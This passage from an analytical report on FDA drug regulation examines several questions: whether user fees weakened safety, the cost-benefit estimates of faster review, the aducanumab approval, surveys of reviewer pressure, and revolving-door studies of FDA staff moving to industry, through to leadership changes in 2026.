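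Those eight are a quarter of all the withdrawals among drugs approved over 35 years. They seem too concentrated to be a steady effect of user fees, which applied in every year from 1993 on. The cluster may instead reflect conditions in that period, when the FDA was approving unusually large numbers of drugs (92 in 1996 and 1997 together). In a 1998 survey that Wolfe helped run, 19 of the 53 FDA medical officers who responded named a total of 27 drugs that they had reviewed in the previous three years and thought the agency should not have approved. The survey is evidence of disagreement inside the FDA, but officers with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

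Frank and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effects of the fees from those of other changes Congress and the FDA made around 1992. The FDA introduced accelerated approval that year, for example. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* found that 34.6% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 had gone through at least one special regulatory program, compared with 64.2% in 2015–2017. In Downing's study, drugs with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. Many of the risks critics attribute to user fees may therefore come from a separate decision to accept less evidence for drugs that very sick people need.

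*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 and found that 36 (69%) later had some safety action. That rate can be misleading, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing's group did not count. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning, four were the subject of an FDA safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. These more serious actions affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%), compared with 32% of all new drugs in Downing's study, though Downing's group probably followed its drugs for longer.

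### What patients gained from earlier drugs

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of faster review against the harms. The researchers used sales figures to estimate how much companies and consumers gained because drugs came to market sooner. Companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. They describe this as equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. (The low end was 180,000 in an earlier version.) They compare this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that the FDA approved under the first two fee agreements and that companies later withdrew.

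The life-years saved are easy to misread. Philipson and colleagues did not count patients who lived longer. They converted money into life-years at what works out to $100,000 each:

$14 billion ÷ $100,000 = 140,000.

Part of that money is companies' profit. The same conversion applied only to consumers' gains gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than 56,000.

The comparison favors faster review less if a life-year is worth more. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, with the higher figure valuing each lost life-year at about $300,000. At that value, the lowest estimate of the benefit, $14 billion, equals only about 47,000 life-years and is smaller than the highest estimate of the harm.

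Sales are also an imperfect measure of how much a drug helps. Olson notes that insured patients don't pay the full price, so demand can exceed what the drug is worth to them, and the estimate of consumers' gains is probably too high. A heavily advertised drug that worked no better than an older one could look very beneficial by this method. However, faster review may encourage companies to develop more drugs. Grabowski and Wang cite research that found a one-year delay in approval could raise drug development costs by 9% to 10%.

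Philipson and colleagues call their harm estimate an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to PDUFA and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, but the estimate also omits injuries from drugs that stayed on the market and relies on voluntary reports to estimate deaths from the withdrawn drugs.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, shows how much estimates of drug deaths can depend on the data used. Philipson and colleagues used voluntary reports and estimated 1,349 deaths. In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal,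 as they assumed, about 39,000 to 62,000 people died. Philipson and colleagues put the loss from each such death at 16.2 years, which would bring the total to between 630,000 and 1 million life-years, at least twice their highest estimate of the program's total gain.

Graham's figures are uncertain too, and Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, dismissed them as coming from a model built on assumptions. It is also unclear how much of the harm PDUFA caused. A longer review would have prevented these deaths only if reviewers had discovered the danger in the extra months. Otherwise Vioxx would have come to market later and probably left it later, after harming a similar number of people.

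Still, one painkiller can reverse the result of this calculation, so it is not a good basis for saying that the program saved lives on balance. The case that many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner is much stronger than the case for any particular total. A person with AIDS in the early 1990s could die during a two-year review, while someone with mild arthritis usually had other painkillers to take.

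### American and European decisions since 2013

The FDA can be compared with the European Medicines Agency, another large regulator funded mostly by industry fees. According to Lau and Seifert, fees were expected to supply 91.5% of the European agency's budget in 2025. The agency has legal deadlines, but it does not renegotiate review goals with industry every five years in return for fees, as the FDA does. Lau and Seifert argue that it is therefore under less economic pressure to decide quickly.

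Between 2013 and 2023 the FDA approved 583 new drugs and the European Medicines Agency approved 424. The gap doesn't show that the FDA was more lenient, because companies sometimes apply only in the United States and some drugs reach European patients through national regulators. Of the 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved, 43 were approved in 2023, and some of those may still have been waiting for a European decision.

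Among drugs approved by both agencies, the European agency's approval came an average of about 0.1 years, or a little over a month, after the FDA's. This measure is crude because Lau and Seifert compared only the calendar years of approval, so a drug approved in December by one agency and the following January by the other counts as a year apart. A few extreme cases, with gaps of up to 11 years, also affect the average. An earlier American approval may not mean a faster review either, because companies often apply to the FDA first. According to a study Lau and Seifert cite, they did so for 72% of cancer drug applications from 2010 to 2019.

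The two agencies usually make the same decision. Lau and Seifert cite a comparison of applications from 2014 to 2016 in which the initial decisions agreed 91% of the time. When they differed, it was often because the agencies had interpreted the same evidence of effectiveness differently, or because the company had applied to the European agency later and given it newer data.

The FDA has been more permissive than the European agency on some drugs and stricter on others. It approved eteplirsen and aducanumab, which the European agency turned down. But Europe approved roxadustat, for anemia in kidney patients, while the FDA refused it over the risk of blood clots. Europe also approved ataluren for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2014, but the FDA turned the application away because it thought there was too little evidence that the drug worked. So each agency accepted a Duchenne drug that the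 other considered unproven. Lau and Seifert chose their examples to illustrate different reasons for rejection, so these cases can't show which agency is stricter overall.

They also did not compare patient outcomes. A more useful study would take drugs that one agency approved long before the other. It would check whether the later agency had learned of a danger in the meantime, and how many people had gone without a good treatment while it waited.

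## Meetings between FDA staff and sponsors

User fees help pay for meetings in which FDA staff advise companies on their trials, often years before the companies apply for approval. The advice can prevent badly designed studies, and better applications can also shorten reviews. But the staff who judge a drug may have helped plan the trials meant to support it.

### The six types of meeting

In its guidance to companies, the FDA (2026) lists six types of formal meeting, each with its own time limits:

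| Type | Purpose | FDA answers the request within | Meeting takes place within |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restarting a stalled project or dealing with an important safety issue | 14 days | 30 days |
| B | Milestones, such as the start of human testing or the submission of an application | 21 days | 60 days |
| B (end of phase) | Mainly plans for the large phase 3 trials, once phase 2 is over | 14 days | 70 days |
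| C | Anything else about development or review, including new surrogate endpoints | 21 days | 75 days |
| D | One or two narrow questions | 14 days | 50 days |
| INTERACT | Unusual problems with a novel product before human testing | 21 days | 75 days |

The company sends its questions in advance, generally no more than ten. The FDA sends back preliminary answers a few days before the meeting, and the company can ask to cancel the meeting if those are enough. An FDA employee chairs the meeting, nobody may record it, and the agency issues minutes within 30 days. The minutes are the official record of what the two sides agreed on, such as a trial's design or statistical tests.

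Earlier FDA guidance listed only three types of meeting, A, B and C. Later PDUFA renewals brought changes, most recently Type D and INTERACT meetings under PDUFA VII (BIO, 2025). According to Arnold & Porter, the PDUFA VIII draft would turn some pilot programs into new kinds of Type C meeting, including one on endpoints for rare-disease trials.

The 1997 renewal required the FDA to meet companies that asked. In fiscal 2001 its drug center agreed to 94% of requests and held 1,021 formal meetings, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), a report by the health department's internal watchdog. A typical meeting took between 124 and 543 hours of staff time. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to

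1,021 × 124 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 63 and 1,021 × 543 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 277,

or the equivalent of roughly 60 to 280 people doing nothing else. Requests kept rising, and in fiscal 2017 the agency missed every one of its goals for scheduling meetings on time, Citeline's *US FDA Struggles To Meet Goals As Drug Sponsors' Meeting Requests Rise* reports. The volume of requests came up again in the PDUFA VIII talks, where industry rejected later meeting dates, according to FDA minutes.

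### How early advice can help

Companies usually can't repair a badly designed trial once it is over. The inspector general's staff observed nine meetings between the FDA and companies. In one, the company planned to test only a sample of its trial participants for toxicity, and the FDA encouraged it to test everyone. In several others, the agency stressed statistical rigor. Advice like this makes a trial more likely to expose a problem with the drug, so close contact can raise standards as well as lower them.

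The inspector general also surveyed FDA staff and companies. Among those who replied, 94% of staff and 96% of companies said that contact during clinical testing contributed to an effective review. This is fairly weak evidence that patients benefit, because the companies were getting free advice and the staff were judging their own work.

The share of applications that the drug center refused to accept for review fell from 17% in 1993 to 4% in 2000. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought better advice might explain part of the fall. Some reviewers, one of whom called the agency a "victim of its own kindness," said the FDA had started accepting applications it should have refused.

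Early advice might also prevent repeat reviews. The drug center approved 15 new molecular entities in fiscal 2001. Eleven of them had needed a major amendment during review, and none of those 11 won approval in the first round. A later FDA-published study of 77 applications suggested that repeat reviews happened partly because companies responded slowly, or not at all, to reviewers' concerns. Raising those concerns earlier would give companies more time to address them. But these studies didn't compare similar drugs with and without early advice, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

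### Advising a company and then judging its drug

The inspector general said the FDA's "dual roles" of adviser and reviewer did not necessarily conflict but needed careful boundaries. If the minutes show that a reviewer accepted a trial's design, the reviewer may find it awkward to say later that the trial wasn't good enough. Reviewers may also start to want a project to succeed after working on it for years.

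The timing of the advice probably matters a lot. If the FDA and a company agree on a test before the trial begins, the drug can still fail it. Once the results are in, staff who help the company analyze them can unintentionally drift toward whichever analysis makes the drug look best. The FDA worked with Biogen on aducanumab after the results were in.

### How the FDA came to approve aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that targets amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both phase 3 trials of the drug because an independent committee found they were unlikely to meet their main goal. The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, who reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents.

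At a conference two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, shared findings from them with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a Type C meeting. At that meeting, in June 2019, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyze the data together, although the data were incomplete and the results of the two trials partly conflicted.

Over the next year, FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The true number is unknown, because 66 of the calls and exchanges were not officially recorded, and there may have been other unrecorded ones. One FDA reviewer said that Biogen kept the records of the joint working group and emailed them to the agency.

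The FDA's statisticians were part of this group at first. In September 2019, one of them concluded that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. From around October, after raising concerns about the analyses, the statisticians were no longer invited to the group's meetings.

An advisory committee considered the drug in November 2020. The FDA and the sponsor normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting, but this time the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff wrote one paragraph and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. Despite the joint document, none of the committee's 11 members recommended approval.

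Dunn had told the committee that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. In April 2021 an internal FDA council of experts also gave unfavorable feedback on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval because the drug reduced plaque. It did not put this idea to the advisory committee or the internal council. The head of the biostatistics office objected that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval, but the heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centers were in favor. The FDA approved the drug on June 7.

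Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover most of the patients, but in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for the drug only in approved or government-supported studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said neither safety nor effectiveness was the reason, so this does not count as a safety withdrawal, but ending the trial left the benefit unconfirmed.

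### Whether this was capture

The FDA has defended its contact with Biogen. "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies," it told reporters, according to Fortune (2022). An internal review, finished eight days before the approval, found no evidence that the contact before Biogen applied was inappropriate, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments. It also said that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint briefing document was a mistake when FDA staff disagreed so much among themselves.

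Part of that defense was Dunn's view that one of the trials might be "a home run." The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees point out that the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to judge that view.

The agency argued more convincingly that data on aducanumab and two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had linked removing amyloid plaque to benefits for patients. In September 2022 a trial of lecanemab in 1,795 people found that the drug slowed their decline, but two months later Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials. Reducing plaque was a more reasonable surrogate than the angriest critics acknowledged, but it could not show that aducanumab itself worked.

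The contact with Biogen almost certainly changed the course of the review. The joint analysis helped revive a drug whose trials the company had abandoned, and the briefing document gave too little weight to the statisticians' doubts. The contact's effect on the final decision is harder to judge, because the document failed to persuade the advisory committee and some of the officials who backed approval came from outside the neuroscience office.

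Harm to patients was limited because few people took the drug. Biogen's 2021 revenue from it was $3 million, enough to pay for about 54 years of treatment at the list price of $56,000 a year. Those patients accepted known risks for an unproven benefit. The potential cost to the public was far larger. Biogen had estimated that Medicare could spend $12 billion on the drug in a single year. Insurers, hospitals and Medicare, rather than the FDA, prevented most of that spending.

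The evidence on industry influence is mixed. Biogen's documents describe a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators," so the closeness was partly deliberate. But Dunn suggested the first formal meeting, and the FDA proposed approving the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Some of Biogen's staff worried that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but the company had no plan to object. A month after approval, following public criticism, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label. These officials seem to have come to share Biogen's goal more than they gave in to the company, which is close to what Kwak means by cultural capture.

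Patients were also pressing for the drug. After the advisory committee's vote, Alzheimer's groups held a "listening session" with FDA leaders. Peter Stein, then head of the Office of New Drugs, said afterward that the agency had heard clearly that patients would accept some uncertainty. Herder accepts that the case fits the usual account of capture but thinks that account is incomplete, because the FDA had been moving for years, partly by choice, toward approving drugs earlier and learning more about them afterward.

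The aducanumab case is good evidence that close contact between FDA staff and a sponsor can damage a review's independence, but much weaker evidence that Biogen's influence caused the approval. The case was also unusual. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined 24 drugs with accelerated approval and found concerns with the FDA's handling of three.

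### What FDA scientists say about pressure

Surveys can show whether pressure extends beyond a few famous cases. For the 2003 report, the inspector general invited 846 people who worked on drug review to take an online survey in late 2002, and 401 (47%) did. Of those who replied, 18% said they "have been pressured to approve or recommend approval" of a drug despite doubts about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The quoted wording comes from the *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* by PEER, a group that represents public employees.

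That is about 72 people. If none of the 445 who did not reply had felt such pressure, the true figure would be

72 ÷ 846 ≈ 9%,

and if all of them had, it would be 61%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with a complaint may have been keener to answer, and others may have stayed silent because they doubted that the survey was anonymous.

Respondents were also not asked who had applied the pressure. It could have come from a company, a manager worried about a deadline, or patients, so the 18% does not measure industry influence.

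The same survey answers can sound reassuring or alarming. The inspector general reported that 64% of FDA respondents were confident in the agency's decisions about drug safety. PEER's *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*, a joint press release with the Union of Concerned Scientists, highlighted the other 36%, who were only somewhat confident or not confident at all, though most of them had chosen "somewhat."

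Some staff also found it hard to disagree openly. In the inspector general's survey, 21% said the FDA's work environment allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. The drug center's survey in 2000 is more reliable, because it went to a random sample of 188 reviewers and 72% replied. A third of respondents did not feel comfortable expressing differing opinions. The inspector general's staff read the files on the 15 new molecular entities approved in fiscal 2001 and found only one documented disagreement. They thought reviewers might be keeping quiet for fear of slowing the process.

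The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, published comments from its 2011 survey of FDA scientists. One scientist at the drug center reported often hearing that senior managers did not want to deal with a dispute. The scientist also said that managers had several times required a special briefing before a recommendation against a drug, but never before a recommendation for approval. Such comments can't show how common the experience was, but they suggest that reviewers could face pressure that favors companies even when no company applies it, because a busy reviewer has a reason to avoid the recommendation that brings extra work. The FDA could check for this imbalance by counting how often managers ask for such briefings before rejections and before approvals.

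## Moves between FDA jobs and industry jobs

Reviewers may also have a personal reason to stay on good terms with drug companies, because one could be their next employer. Staff move in both directions between regulators and the industries they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. Most research on the FDA concerns people who leave for industry.

Drug companies have good reason to hire FDA staff. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral dissertation in accounting at Michigan State University, cites an estimate that each day's delay in approval costs a company an average of $1 million, so an employee who can get a drug approved even a day or two sooner is worth a large salary. Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, said companies could pay staff twice what the agency did.

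### Pleasing an employer or impressing one

One theory is that regulators who hope for an industry job go easy on companies. They could do this without being promised a job or even discussing one. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who has studied the question, suggested in a Q&A in *The Scientist* that the prospect of a move might make a reviewer want "to be agreeable, to get along, to move things through."

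A rival theory, which Yang traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, holds that the prospect of an industry job can make reviewers more thorough. If companies want to hire someone who knows what the FDA will object to, a reviewer who never objects isn't much use to them. Companies can't measure expertise directly, so an ambitious reviewer has reason to show it in their reviews. The prospect of a better-paid job may also attract able people to the agency.

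The theories make different predictions about reviews done before a move. If reviewers are trying to please, those who later move to industry should approve more drugs or weaker ones, particularly from companies they would like to join. If they are trying to impress, their reviews should be longer and more thorough, and they should miss fewer problems. The same reviewer might do both, being demanding in general but lenient with a company they want to join.

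Research on other regulators gives some support to each theory. Yang cites studies in which aggressive lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, were more likely to get jobs at private law firms, and lenient bank supervisors were less likely to move into finance. But patent examiners seem to have been lenient toward prospective employers. Credit-rating analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except when they rated the banks that went on to hire them. These findings don't settle what happens in drug review, because a law firm may value an aggressive litigator more than a drug company values a reviewer who is hard to satisfy.

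### How many reviewers go to industry

Prasad and Jeffrey Bien, both then at Oregon Health & Science University, published a count in 2016. They identified 55 reviewers who had worked on approved cancer and blood drugs from 2001 through 2010, then looked for their later jobs in public sources such as LinkedIn. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of the 55 had left the agency, and 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. That gives two percentages:

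15 ÷ 55 ≈ 27% of all the reviewers, and 15 ÷ 26 ≈ 58% of those who left.

A little over a quarter of the 55 reviewers in the study went to industry, and more than half had not left the FDA. People sometimes misquote the study as finding that more than half of all reviewers went to industry.

The 55 reviewers all worked in one specialty, so they were not a random sample of FDA reviewers. Prasad chose that specialty because it produces many new drugs and he thought its reviewers had a lot of autonomy, partly because so many cancer trials rely on surrogate endpoints such as tumor shrinkage. The study also left out anyone who had worked only on rejected drugs, since the FDA keeps its refusals secret. Even for a random sample of 55, the 95% interval for the 27% would run from about 17% to 40%. The share may be an underestimate, because Bien and Prasad could not trace every reviewer's later job,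 as The Hospitalist reports.

The study found no impropriety, but counting job moves could hardly have revealed any. Finding out whether reviewers who later took industry jobs went easy on companies requires comparing their reviews with those of other reviewers.

### What future movers did as reviewers

Yang collected the names of 1,738 reviewers from documents on drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2019, and matched 724 of them to LinkedIn profiles. By May 2021, 142 of the 724 (20%) had joined drug companies that had submitted applications during the period. They made up about 41% of those who had left the FDA, compared with 58% in Bien and Prasad's study. Yang's definition of a move to industry was narrower, and some of her reviewers had had little time to leave. But people who change jobs may be more likely to keep a LinkedIn profile, which would raise her figures.

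She linked the 724 reviewers to 1,121 applications and used three outcomes. Two were meant to detect leniency: whether the FDA approved the drug without first refusing it, and how many side-effect reports the drug later received. The third, the number of days from submission to final approval, stood in for effort. In simplified form, her main model is

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Mover + controls + company effect + error,

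where Y is one of the outcomes and Mover is 1 for a reviewer who later joined a drug company and 0 for anyone else. The company effect means that β₁ compares future movers with other reviewers handling applications from the same company.

Applications handled by FDA staff who later moved to industry were no more likely than others to win approval at the first attempt. They took about 3% longer, or roughly two weeks on an average of 489 days. The resulting drugs had about 10% more side-effect reports, but this difference was only weakly significant with all of Yang's controls included, and the 95% interval runs from 1% fewer reports to 23% more.

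The results change when Yang separates junior reviewers from senior ones, such as team leaders and directors. The percentages and 95% intervals below are calculated from her estimates and standard errors.

| Future movers compared with colleagues of the same rank | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without an earlier refusal | 0.5 percentage points less likely (3 less to 2 more) | 3.7 points more likely (1 less to 8 more) |
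| Time from submission to approval | 5% longer (2% to 8% longer) | 1% longer (1% shorter to 3% longer) |
| Later side-effect reports | 4% fewer (14% fewer to 8% more) | 17% more (2% to 35% more) |

Yang concludes that junior reviewers try to impress employers and senior ones try to please them. She argues that each group does what is easiest for it. Junior reviewers have time to be thorough but would struggle to get a weak drug past colleagues, while senior reviewers have more authority and less time.

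This is plausible, but the measures are rather indirect. A team reviews each application, so every reviewer on the team gets the same outcome, whoever was responsible. The time to approval also includes months the company spent answering questions, so it is a poor measure of how hard the reviewers worked.

The difficulty of the drugs could also explain much of this pattern, as it could in the studies of deadlines, if companies most want to hire the people who know such drugs best. Yang controls for how novel the drug was, whether it had priority review, how many Medicare patients used it and several other factors, but not for the disease it treated, which Olson did control for.

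### Whether the movers were different anyway

Reviewers who leave for industry may have differed from their colleagues from the start. Yang found no significant differences between the two groups in sex, education, rank or length of service, but they could have differed in other ways.

A better test would be how reviewers treated the companies that later hired them, but only 32 of the 7,352 pairings of a reviewer with an application involved the reviewer's future employer. Yang used location instead, assuming that people prefer jobs in places they like. She took the city of each mover's first industry job as a sign of where that person wanted to live, then checked whether the same reviewer had treated companies near that city differently from distant ones. Comparing each reviewer only with themselves removes any fixed difference between movers and everyone else. It also partly addresses the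 problem of difficult drugs, if reviewers mostly stay in one field.

Drugs from nearby companies had more side-effect reports. Yang's estimate implies that halving the distance went with about 8% more:

2^0.116 ≈ 1.08.

Reviews of nearby companies' drugs also took slightly longer. But about a third of the companies were in California or New Jersey, so the nearby ones were often in an industry hub, and drugs from those hubs may differ in ways the controls don't account for.

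Yang repeated the test with the location of each reviewer's first American college, which the reviewer could not have chosen with a particular drug application in mind. Reviews again varied with distance only among reviewers who later moved to industry. This counts against the idea that reviewers simply favor companies from home.

Some of Yang's further checks support her findings less strongly than the dissertation implies. When she left out reviewers who had been promoted within the FDA, the overall increase in side-effect reports fell from about 10% to 4%, although she describes the results as holding up. When she sorted distances into five groups, the college result appears with the opposite sign. That could be a labeling mistake, but it needs an explanation.

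The study provides some evidence that senior reviewers were lenient, but not enough to be confident. The main model treats a review from ten years before a move the same as one from the final month. If reviewers were trying to get industry jobs, their behavior should change as they got closer to leaving, and researchers could look for this in the same data.

### What companies gain from a former reviewer

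Former reviewers could help a company by using their expertise to prepare better drugs and applications, or by using their connections to get weak ones approved. Expertise should lead to fewer problems after approval, while connections should lead to more approvals without better drugs.

For each application, Yang added up the months of FDA review experience that the company's former FDA reviewers had. Companies with more of this experience were more likely to win approval at the first attempt, and their drugs had fewer side-effect reports. Review times did not change significantly. These results mostly support the expertise theory.

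The estimated effect is suspiciously large, however. Suppose a company with no former reviewers hired people with a total of 52 months' experience, a figure that about a quarter of the applications reached or exceeded. Yang's estimate implies that its side-effect reports would change by a factor of

53^(−0.168) ≈ 0.51,

so they would fall by about half. (The 95% interval runs from 5% to 72% fewer.) A few former reviewers seem unlikely to achieve this alone, particularly since a drug's basic dangers depend on its chemistry. Companies that hired them may have been improving in other ways at the same time.

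Experience from senior FDA posts was associated with more first-time approvals but no significant fall in side-effect reports. Junior experience was associated with fewer side-effect reports but no significant rise in first-time approvals. Yang thinks the senior people were better at navigating the process. But she had also said that influence would lead to more approvals without clearly better drugs, so her data can't really rule out influence. The contrast between senior and junior experience may not be real, because the differences between their estimates were far from statistically significant.

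### Many people check each decision

Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's second-ranking official until 2011, told KFF Health News that a decision is rarely up to one person because the agency has so many checks. He thought it would be very difficult for someone to act inappropriately without being caught. He also argued that former staff help the public by making sure companies have done all the relevant research before they apply.

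The first argument seems strong for junior reviewers. Each covers a single discipline, such as statistics or pharmacology, and supervisors read the results. Yang's findings are consistent with this. Overall, reviewers who later moved to industry were no more likely to give a drug first-time approval, and the drugs reviewed by the junior ones had no excess of side-effect reports.

A large review team is a weaker safeguard against the influence of people at the top. With eteplirsen, Woodcock's view prevailed over that of the reviewers below her, and the FDA approved aducanumab despite the statisticians' objections. Both cases show that a senior official's judgment can outweigh the checks, though neither is evidence that anyone was thinking about a job. A large team is also less of a safeguard if several of its members hope to work in the same industry. In Yang's study, 62% of the applications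 had at least one reviewer who later moved to industry, and she could trace fewer than half of the reviewers.

Yang's results on side effects give some support to Sharfstein's second argument. Yang warns that a broad ban on moves could cut off useful information. Such a ban could also make it harder for the FDA to recruit, since some people presumably accept government pay because they expect to earn more later.

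### What former officials may do

Federal law restricts whom former officials can contact more than where they can work. They may never contact the government on a new employer's behalf to influence a specific matter, such as a drug application, that they personally and substantially worked on. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year in government. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not approach their old agency about any official business. People often call this a cooling-off period, but it doesn't stop them from taking an industry job the day after they leave. While FDA employees are negotiating a job with a company, they must stay out of matters that affect it.

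All these limits on former officials concern contact "with the intent to influence," a phrase quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Departing FDA staffers told they can still influence the agency*. Former officials can still advise colleagues who then make the contact.

For its investigation *Revolving door* (Doshi, 2024), the medical journal *The BMJ* used a freedom of information request to get emails from the FDA's ethics staff to two officials who were leaving for Moderna, the covid vaccine manufacturer. Doran Fink had spent his last three years at the agency mainly on covid vaccines, and Jaya Goswami had reviewed Moderna's. The emails explained that the lobbying restrictions did not prohibit other activities, "including working 'behind the scenes.'" Similar advice had been on an FDA web page since June 2017.

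Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, called this a "critical, critical loophole." In his reading, a former official could run a lobbying campaign as long as someone else made the calls. The FDA disagreed with that description. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door* quotes a spokesperson as saying that work behind the scenes "does not necessarily equate to direct or indirect lobbying activities."

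Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, was probably right to separate the ethics staff's advice from the law itself. He thought the staff were just doing their job by explaining the law, but it troubled him that the law let a former official direct efforts from behind the scenes, especially on something that person had worked on in government.

The gap matters because the advice is a large part of what a company is buying. A former reviewer can explain which weakness in a trial will worry a particular team and how to present it, without speaking to that team. This is often harmless and may lead the company to fix the weakness. An earlier BMJ investigation reported that Goswami later worked on Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus. The office that she and Fink had left was likely to review the vaccine, according to BMJ Group's *The BMJ reveals how lax rules enable a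 revolving door culture* (2023).

The emails show what the officials were allowed to do, but they are not evidence that either of them went easy on Moderna while at the FDA. In June 2024 members of Congress introduced two bills to stop former health officials from joining the boards of drug and device manufacturers. As Doshi describes them, the bills would have affected few ordinary reviewers, who tend to become employees or consultants. Neither bill had passed when he wrote.

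### Senior appointees

BMJ Group reported in 2024 that every FDA commissioner since 2000 had gone on to work for industry. Margaret Hamburg, who left the post in 2015, said in 2016 that she would wait a couple of years before joining the board of any company the FDA regulated. She thought the perception of a revolving door was damaging to everyone, but called it "unfortunate" that people wanted a complete division between the agency and industry.

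The pattern is less extreme among political appointees across the whole health department. *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) covers appointments made between 2004 and 2020. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of Revolving Door in Washington* counts 766 appointees. About 15% (roughly 115 people) had come straight from private industry, and 32% (roughly 245) went there afterwards.

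Net losses to industry were largest at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agency that runs Medicare, not at the FDA. Healthcare Dive reports that more than half of appointees there left for private companies. Industry here includes insurers, technology firms and consultancies as well as drug companies. The figures cover only political appointees, which excludes career reviewers.

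Kanter and Carpenter warn that officials hoping for a job may favor the companies that could offer one. They don't regard the revolving door as a problem in itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *One-third of HHS appointees hop to industry jobs, raising conflict-of-interest concerns*. There is much less research on people who arrive from industry. They may bring useful knowledge of how companies develop drugs, along with the habits of thought that Kwak calls cultural capture.

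### Departures and appointments in 2026

The FDA's leadership has changed unusually fast since Makary resigned as commissioner on May 12, 2026. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. In August President Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide, as permanent commissioner, but he withdrew her nomination in November as support among Senate Republicans wavered (AP, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton*, 2026). Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

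Sara Brenner, a former second-in-command at the FDA and an ally of Kennedy, will replace Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that Jeff Vacirca is due to become deputy commissioner for drugs early in 2027. Some analysts think the agency will now have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

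The centers that review medicines have had somewhat steadier leadership since September, when the health department made two acting directors permanent. Michael Davis, who runs the drug center, was its deputy director for about a year before becoming acting head in May. Karim Mikhail, previously an adviser at the agency, runs the biologics center.

These changes have more to do with politics than with industry jobs. Still, someone who expects to hold a post for only a few months has more reason than usual to think about their next job. An acting chief may worry more about keeping the administration's support than about pleasing companies.

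Staff losses lower down may matter more for drug review. The FDA lost more than 3,000 people in about a year, including heads of divisions, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026). In November it still had over 1,000 open jobs, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. The departures give companies and the firms that advise them many more former officials to choose from. In 2026, for example, the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader hired a former FDA chief counsel with more than 35 years at the agency, according to Law360's *Hogan Lovells Cadwalader Hires FDA Chief Counsel*. The vacancies also make it harder for the FDA to adopt rules that put off applicants.

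The existing studies cover reviews from 2001 to 2019, so they can't show how the mass departures have affected decisions. But the departures might help researchers address the problem of selection. Reviewers who lost their jobs unexpectedly had not planned to leave, so they had less reason to court an employer beforehand. If enough of them have since joined drug companies, researchers could compare their earlier reviews with those of colleagues who chose to go. Finding more side-effect reports only for drugs reviewed by those who chose to leave would be much better evidence of leniency than anything available now.

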